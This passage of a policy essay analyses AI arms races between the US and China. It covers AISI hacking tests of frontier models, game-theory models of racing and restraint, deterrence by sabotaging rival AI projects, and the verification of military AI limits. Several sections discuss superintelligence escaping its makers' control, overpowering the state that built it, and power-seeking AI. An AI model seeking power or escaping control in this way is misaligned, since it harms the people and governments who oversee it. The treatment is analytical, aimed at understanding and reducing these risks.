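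Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of, but they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it applies equally to Aschenbrenner's confidence that superintelligence would succeed.

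### Leaks and lags

An overwhelming lead might also be brief. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race metaphor suits the Moon landing but not AI, because AI has no point at which one side has won. They see only a few ways to make a military lead permanent, and advocates of winning the race rarely mention them. The leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force submission.

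Without such steps, Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers also copy by distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, accused three of them of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Sometimes rivals need only see from a product launch that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that uses extra computing power to reason before it answers. The company kept its methods quiet, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

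A rival can distill only a model it can question, so a government or company that kept its strongest system to itself would be much harder to copy from. Spies might still steal the system, and Aschenbrenner, like Arbel and Tokson, thought this could happen easily. He believed someone could pass on the key algorithms in a one-hour call, and concluded that the laboratories needed far better security. But Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have resisted copying for decades, because building them takes factories and know-how that nobody can download. An American lead in chips may therefore outlive a lead in models.

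A lag of a few months matters more when AI is progressing faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a country four months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, a country with the same lag could handle tasks only one-sixteenth as long.

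Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate like that. They write that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks. China is strong on electricity; Aschenbrenner himself noted that in ten years it had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

### Inventing and spreading

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether being first matters as much as either side of this argument assumes. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve for decades and are used across the whole economy. He argues that the countries that gained most from them were those that spread them most widely, even when others led in invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemicals,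 but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this to the United States spreading machine-based manufacturing through its industries and training many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, many Americans feared Japan's lead in consumer electronics and some computer components, but Japan never overtook the United States, which was better at putting computers to use.

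If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier will matter less than how well a country's engineers, factories and ministries can use last year's model. China's plan to apply AI throughout its economy then looks like a serious strategy, though Ding argues that China is weaker at spreading technology than at producing it. But his evidence covers decades of economic growth, and a war can be over in weeks. It also comes from technologies that did not help invent their successors, whereas Aschenbrenner expects AI to do so.

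Armed forces face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to pass through factories, training and thousands of small decisions before any unit can fight with it. Hegseth's order that the Pentagon receive new commercial models within 30 days shortens one part of that process, but not the years of retraining.

### The evidence from 2026

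AISI's tests in December 2026 are among the best evidence that one generation of AI can bring a large jump. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

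The models started with network access but no passwords, and had to take control of the most protected group of computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its previous tests. A model first completed the institute's easier simulation only in April, when AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts.

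The test was easier than an attack on a defended military system would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models better access at the start than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not show AI could evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes similarly uneven progress on other challenges. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard ones was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, but it solved none of the most difficult.

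A state with only the older model would face a serious gap, since it would lack a capability altogether, but the gap may not last. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in the spring an OpenAI model matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the easier simulation. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* adds that AISI thinks comparable abilities may appear in 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A lag of about a year or less would give the leading state time to do a lot of damage, but not to establish lasting dominance.

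In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A government that made such a discovery alone and kept it secret might have been able to exploit it for months or years. But the two competing companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that the next competitor may not be far behind. In a joint statement, the companies warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research.

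Organisations can also avoid the weaknesses by switching to the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, which are not affected. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. Until organisations switch, anyone who knows how to exploit the flaws could attack their systems. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked the companies to suspend this research. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

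### Winning a battle and ending a rivalry

Fearon thinks AI will not undo nuclear deterrence but accepts that it could win battles. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects that the first armies to exploit better AI targeting will be able to seize or hold territory that nuclear powers do not consider vital. His most worrying example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by using AI to disable American forces, which are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

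He guesses that once several countries have such AI, it will favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground in view of sensors. Cyber operations might discourage war a little, because a commander who cannot tell whether the enemy has penetrated his systems has less reason to trust a complicated plan. This holds only if both sides are roughly equal. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks and shut down its rival's would have a strong incentive to use the advantage quickly.

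Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers over vital interests to an auction rather than a wrestling match. The stronger wrestler usually wins, but a poorer bidder who cares more can win an auction, and in a nuclear crisis the bids are risks of nuclear war. A Chinese or American government that was losing a conventional war over Taiwan could still raise that risk. Superior AI would improve a country's position in the fighting, but it would not determine how much risk each side was willing to run.

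Aschenbrenner's own example fits this distinction. The coalition, which aimed only to liberate Kuwait, won the Gulf War overwhelmingly against a country without nuclear weapons, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A lead that wins such a campaign is valuable, and the fear of facing one is a good reason for Taiwan and the United States to invest in defences. But to end the rivalry, either side would need something like Aschenbrenner's superintelligence, the ability to keep rivals from copying it, and a way around nuclear retaliation. Automated research now looks close enough that nobody should rule this out, but there is no evidence yet that anyone could get around nuclear retaliation.

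### A false belief can still start a war

Governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. States have started preventive wars before because they expected a rival to become too powerful to resist later.

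Suppose a government expects a rival's permanent dominance to do it 100 units of harm, and a war to prevent this to do it 30. It has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 30 per cent. The real chance might be 2 per cent, but a government that believed it was 40 per cent would attack. If the rival has nuclear weapons and the expected harm from war rises to 90, the government would have to think the chance of dominance was above 90 per cent.

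That is one reason Rendall and colleagues think preventive war over AI is far from certain. They also note that politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack on data centres might not destroy a rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think it might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war. Some strategists would deter rivals from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

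AI capability is unusually easy to misjudge, because nobody can count it in a data centre the way satellites count missile silos, and tests of AI are often imprecise. Two governments could each conclude that they were ahead, and both might go into a crisis expecting to win. Each could also believe that the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

Aschenbrenner warned that countries would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing centres before the rival's lead became irreversible. Yet he also recommended that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would then have the most reason to attack, unless it trusted the American promise not to interfere in its affairs. That promise would be hard to believe, because the United States would soon be able to break it without consequence.

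Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the danger lies in the long uncertain period before anyone has very powerful AI, and that a faster and more open race could leave less room for miscalculation. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Openness would still reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's call for secrecy to protect a lead. Secrecy that keeps out spies would also prevent a nervous rival from learning that a laboratory has not built a decisive weapon.

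## When do rivals who distrust each other gain from restraint?

Two governments that distrust each other can both do better by holding back than by racing, as long as each expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Game theorists have worked out when that expectation is reasonable, and several have modeled races to develop powerful AI. The models' results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how long the rivalry will last, how much each side minds falling behind and how bad a shared disaster would be.

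### Playing more than once

In the payoff table used earlier, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 1. Rivals who face that choice every year can make their restraint conditional. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A government that cheats gains 1 this year, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, because it gets 2 instead of 3.

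Whether a government gains by cheating depends on how much it cares about the future. If a payoff next year is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now, the later losses add up to d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d), which equals or exceeds the gain of 1 when d is at least 0.5. The value of d depends on both the government's patience and the chance that the rivalry will last another year, so leaders who expect a war or a decisive breakthrough soon have little reason to hold back.

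Slow detection makes restraint harder. If the other side takes two years to notice, the cheater gets the payoff of 4 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.71. The threat to race forever is also dangerous, because one false alarm would end the arrangement. A milder punishment would make the arrangement more robust to mistakes but deter cheating less. Mutual racing remains stable however patient both sides are, because neither gains by stopping alone.

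### What hostility does to the sums

These thresholds assume that each government cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco's formula, described earlier, adds a penalty for falling behind. In a rescaled version that is easier to work with, each government subtracts h times its rival's payoff from its own. At h = 0 it doesn't care how the rival does, and at h = 1 it cares only about the gap between the two payoffs.

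| Hostility (h) | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone | Weight on the future needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Restraint requires governments to give the future a weight of (1 + 2h)/(2 + h) relative to the present. At h = 1 the game is zero-sum, and a government would have to value the distant future as much as the present, which effectively rules restraint out. The weapons and their costs are the same in all three rows, so hostility alone makes the contest zero-sum. A government at h = 1 would also be indifferent to a disaster that hurt both countries equally, which would be strange for a state that wants to survive.

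Grieco's penalty k corresponds to an h of k/(1 + k), so h is 0.5 when k is 1 and approaches but never reaches 1 as k grows without limit. Even so, a k of 9 gives an h of 0.9 and a threshold of about 0.97, which few governments could meet.

Where the hostility comes from also matters. Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that even states that don't care about gaps for their own sake can worry that a rival that gains more will use the advantage to attack later. If attacking would do the attacker little harm, even a small gap is dangerous and cooperation breaks down, but states can live with the gap if attacking would be ruinous. On this view, h depends on weapons as much as on governments. Nuclear arsenals keep it down between Washington and Beijing, and AI that could disarm a nuclear power would raise it, even if neither government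 changed its aims.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal concluded that relative gains seriously obstruct cooperation mainly between two states that care little about their absolute gains. When there are only two states, one's relative gain is the other's loss, but when there are many, two that cooperate both gain on the rest, so refusing a deal can also mean falling behind. The contest between the United States and China over the most advanced AI is close to the two-state case, so his result gives less reason to expect cooperation there than in trade. A third state can even make arms restraint harder, because Russia could catch up while the United States and China held back.

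### Cutting corners to finish first

Repeated play assumes there is always another round. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends as soon as one team builds a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because taking care slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

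A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. If one of them cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings a benefit of εse/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε, at a cost of ε/2. The benefit and the cost balance when

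s = μ/(2e), with a maximum of 1.

When enmity (e) and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (μ) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving enmity reduces that chance to zero, while halving μ instead raises it to 75 per cent. Adding a third team while keeping both values at 1 raises it to 67 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes things worse. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1:

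| Enmity | Neither knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that a more open race would leave less room for miscalculation. Openness might prevent a mistaken attack but still encourage both sides to take more risks when developing AI. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder building trust, which they propose as one way to lower enmity, along with sharing discoveries and merging projects.

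In the race model, there is one winner, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and competitors cannot make binding agreements or attack each other. These assumptions fit a race to superintelligence better than they fit the weapons that armed forces are buying now. A drone swarm that malfunctions mostly hurts the side that launched it, so its owner has a selfish reason to test it. Faulty AI in a nuclear warning system is closer to the model because the resulting disaster would not be limited to one side.

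### A prize against a shared risk

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, weighed the prize for building AGI first against the danger of rushing. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. At the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or an uncontrolled AI. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

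(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, and coming first is worth 60 more than coming second, so the gain is 12. If the shared cost is 5, each country gets 70 from mutual restraint, 65 from mutual acceleration and 77 from accelerating alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 20, accelerating alone yields 62, which is less than the 70 from mutual restraint. The game is then the stag hunt described earlier, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to.

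Yet a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, however large the harm, because it will suffer that harm anyway. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger, in which case holding back alone could sometimes make sense. They also assume that both countries have the same estimate of the risk. If Chinese leaders put the harm at 20 and American leaders put it at 5, the Americans would accelerate even if certain of Chinese restraint.

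RAND also modelled the game over many rounds, with AGI arriving at random and ending it. In the example with a cost of 5, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 7 if AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one pace and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cautious development needs to yield only about 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone to cancel that gain. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to yield 7 more. The required difference is smaller if countries can respond to acceleration by accelerating too. When AGI is far enough off, it is enough for mutual caution to yield more in the meantime than mutual racing.

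Repeated play gives rivals less reason for restraint if AI is about to take over AI research, as the AI Futures Project expects, because the competition would then have a final round. Competition in drones and targeting software has no such round, so the repeated game is a reasonable guide there.

### How bad would a disaster have to be?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a simpler test. A government deciding whether to break a mutual pause must compare the value of victory with the risk of an AI that kills or overpowers everyone. If that disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make the government prefer the pause. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent risk is enough. If it is only as bad as victory is good, the risk has to reach 50 per cent.

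How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect this test, because a government that breaks a pause alone isn't going to lose the race, but it does affect how much trust each side needs. Suppose racing carries a 20 per cent risk of a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a government should pause once it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause too. If losing is five times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Someone who sees the rivalry as a contest of values can therefore accept a pause, but needs more reassurance than someone who sees an ordinary rival.

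Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one side be ahead and allowed for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. They assume that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about the technology, their formulas give these results:

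| Cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure anyone can win has less to gain from a sprint.

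Mutual restraint can fail when one state has a large lead. Suppose one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both move at the same pace, and a catastrophe would be two or three times as bad as victory is good. The leader then does best to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. An American lead might therefore make caution easier for America but harder to obtain from China. That is a problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to offer Beijing a deal once America is clearly winning.

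In this model a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, so the pause is closer to very careful development than to a halt. The outcome also depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly believe it would be severe, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since revoked. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

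### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that Chinese or Russian leaders would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and have reason to attack its data centres before it finished. Tight security wouldn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the project's secrets, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

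The same assumptions make losing control of the system worse, because a machine that could overpower the armies of great powers could also overpower the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals would notice and match a gradual one. They argue that such a jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the machine. Even if its makers kept control, a handful of people would hold enough power to overthrow the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

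They conclude that each side's first choice is mutual restraint, which makes the race a stag hunt, or what they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A government should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so it could accept quite imperfect inspection. With the milder stag-hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it would need to see at least a 50 per cent chance. Their optimism about how little trust is needed depends on the payoffs they chose.

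They also describe a case in which a rational government races anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will build it.

Someone who favours racing can also avoid the trap by rejecting a step in the argument. They might think superintelligence will be fairly easy to control, or doubt, as Rendall and colleagues do, that anyone would bomb a nuclear power's data centres. A leader who expected to be among the few in charge of superintelligence might not count the concentration of power as a drawback. But the prize is hard to separate from the danger, because anyone who calls superintelligence decisive has to explain why rivals would let it be built. If it isn't decisive, there is less reason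 to race.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about arms control only for superintelligence. They think it is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence: a country could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the winning system. At best, racing harder reduces the first risk, and it can increase the other two. They also question Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe. That would work only if the leading government wanted to use the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

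They add that when there are several developers, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone. They admit that nobody knows how likely superintelligence is to escape control, and base their argument on how much would be lost if it did. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher.

### Deterrence by sabotage

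Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call their system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The methods range from covertly spoiling the training of a model to physically attacking data centres.

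In the payoff table, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive, and it can deter even if sabotage isn't certain. Suppose successful sabotage cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 1. If the chance of successful sabotage is above one in three, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

The threat of sabotage must meet demanding conditions to deter a bid for AI dominance. Rivals must notice the bid in time and be able to stop it without starting a war that would be worse for them than the bid itself. They must also leave alone a state that holds back, since a state that expects sabotage either way has no reason for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and be more open about what happens inside them.

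They consider sabotage relatively easy, the claim critics dispute most. An essay by a RAND researcher, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to see than a missile launch. The ability to sabotage may also become one-sided. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that a state with a large enough lead in AI could use that lead to interfere with its rivals' development.

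Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Another reply is that sabotage need only delay a project until the rival catches up, which is much easier than destroying it. That is plausible for one laboratory with a small lead, but less convincing for a country with many data centres that could resume work within weeks. Repeated attacks would also repeat the risk of war.

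*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. Cooperation brings both countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers want. Sabotage may deter racing if governments reserve it for punishment, but otherwise it just gives them another way to fight, and a country that finds malware in its data centre can't easily tell whether it is being punished or simply attacked.

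Karl Mueller, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three kinds of ways to avert such attacks: protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the attacker. The first two conflict with MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain each state. A state that hardened its data centres or deterred saboteurs would weaken that threat and so free itself to bid for dominance.

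Some useful steps don't depend on how the rival responds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter hostile AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Rendall and colleagues recommend that governments share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

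During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An American government could similarly share methods for controlling AI with China, without any promise from Beijing. But better control may also let China deploy powerful systems sooner, so Washington would have to choose methods that reduce accidents more than they speed up deployment.

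## Could limits on military AI be verified?

Washington could share safety methods without any promise from Beijing, but a limit on military AI would need one. Premise 4 in the case for investment is that no such promise would bind a rival. The models of repeated play give this some support, because in them restraint is the better strategy only when each side notices cheating fairly quickly. Much therefore depends on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Verification looks feasible for some limits and is close to hopeless for others.

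### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits of every kind. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They make six claims that do not all stand or fall together:

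- China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat.
- Americans would obey a treaty because their courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not.
- A general slowdown would help China, which is behind in advanced models and chips.
- Inspectors could not see a violation. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory".
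- Controls on the inputs to AI already leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.
- Even cheating that everyone knows about may go unpunished, as Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles did.

They conclude that Washington should deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

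China's intentions matter less than they seem to, and the claims about detection and punishment matter most, because a state that expects others to catch and punish it gains little by cheating. The argument about slowdowns would hold even if China kept its word, but only against limits that slow research, and a promise to keep software from launching nuclear weapons would not slow American laboratories.

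Dodge and Hochberg's proposal for strict export controls also fits poorly with their claim that computing time, trained models, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", because strict controls work only if somebody knows where the chips go. They could fairly reply that export controls are useful even when some chips get through, but inspections are also useful when they miss some violations. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing their claims about detection. That is no reason to dismiss the claims, but the section does not discuss any of the inspection methods that researchers have proposed.

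### What an inspector gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspections that reveal enough to catch a cheat may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Arming is expensive, so rivals should prefer a deal that leaves them just as strong for less money. Distrust alone cannot explain why such deals are rare, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

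In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches. Leaving out the cost of the attempt and any discounting of the future, cheating does not pay if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G.

Here λ is the chance that a cheating state finishes the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side catches it if it does not finish. S is the most the cheating state could lose by forfeiting the rewards of the deal, and G is how much better off it would be with the weapon than if caught. The faster a state can finish the weapon, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. If S is 4 and G is 10, a state with a 10 per cent chance of finishing must face at least a 17 per cent chance of detection, and a state with a 30 per cent chance of finishing must face at least a 64 per cent chance.

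Countries can sometimes verify arms limits with satellites and spies, without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories making civilian planes could quickly switch to military ones. Inspectors could have told civilian production from military production, but British ministers feared that inspections would expose how few weapons Britain had.

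A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to look there, because the same office had hidden the weapons programmes. But Iraq also had reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to get Saddam overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. They could easily make the same mistake about China, whose government is generally secretive.

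Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that limit what inspectors learn. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without exposing the technical details of permitted missiles. A third party trusted by both sides could similarly report only whether a state was complying.

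Coe and Vaynman's history also weakens Dodge and Hochberg's argument from Versailles. British and French officials thought that the intrusive Allied inspections in Germany after the First World War had worked. The later failure came mostly from a lack of political will, which better inspections would not have fixed.

### Why AI is a hard case

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, looking at how easily outsiders can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, that access exposes many other secrets. Technologies with both problems, including cyber weapons, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. Biological weapons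 are the only technology in this zone with a treaty, but that treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different, so American analysts could tell them apart. Military and civilian drones became harder to tell apart when cheap commercial models spread.

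Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in code and inspecting that code could reveal a great deal about other systems. This is an extrapolation, since their data cover weapons but not technologies that improve them. "Military AI" is also too broad to classify as one thing. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a small town is much easier to find than a few lines of code in a drone.

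### A ban on a class of autonomous weapons

Suppose a treaty banned weapons that select and attack people without a human order. An inspector could count a country's drones and examine their warheads, cameras and radio links. But the same drone could wait for an operator's command or choose its own targets, depending on its software. As the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence pointed out, the inspector would have to read the code. Armies would resist, because a rival who knew how a drone recognised a tank could design decoys to fool it. The inspector would also have to confirm that the drone would run the same code in a war.

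An army could evade the ban by keeping lawful software on its drones in peacetime and storing another version for war. Installing it might take only hours or days, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning detection would have to be nearly certain. Armies would also have a strong motive to switch, because a drone that loses its radio link to jamming is of little use unless it can finish the attack alone. Wreckage and the drones' behaviour in combat might eventually expose the violation, but it would be hard to prove that no operator had given the order to attack.

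A ban defined by hardware would be easier to check. Vaynman and Volpe classify submarines and cruise missiles as easy to distinguish from civilian technology, and states have agreed to limits on both. Governments could probably also limit very large uncrewed submarines, because they could count the hulls. Such a limit would not cover the small, cheap drones that are spreading fastest.

### Human control of nuclear launch

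An inspector in a launch centre would see officers at their desks, but could not tell whether software elsewhere could send the launch order without them, or whether an officer who had to approve a computer's recommendation would have time to question it. The conflict between transparency and security is especially severe here, because an inspection thorough enough to settle these points would show a rival how to disable the launch system in a first strike.

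A government could build an automatic system in secret and leave it off until a crisis, when turning it on might take only minutes. It could also technically keep a promise to keep humans in control by leaving an officer in place with only seconds to decide.

A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions depends less on verification than most promises do. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger, but it would not become safer by automating its own. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision themselves, since an automated system could respond to a faulty warning by starting a war they did not want. A government that wanted to use an automated system as a threat would have to reveal it to deter anyone.

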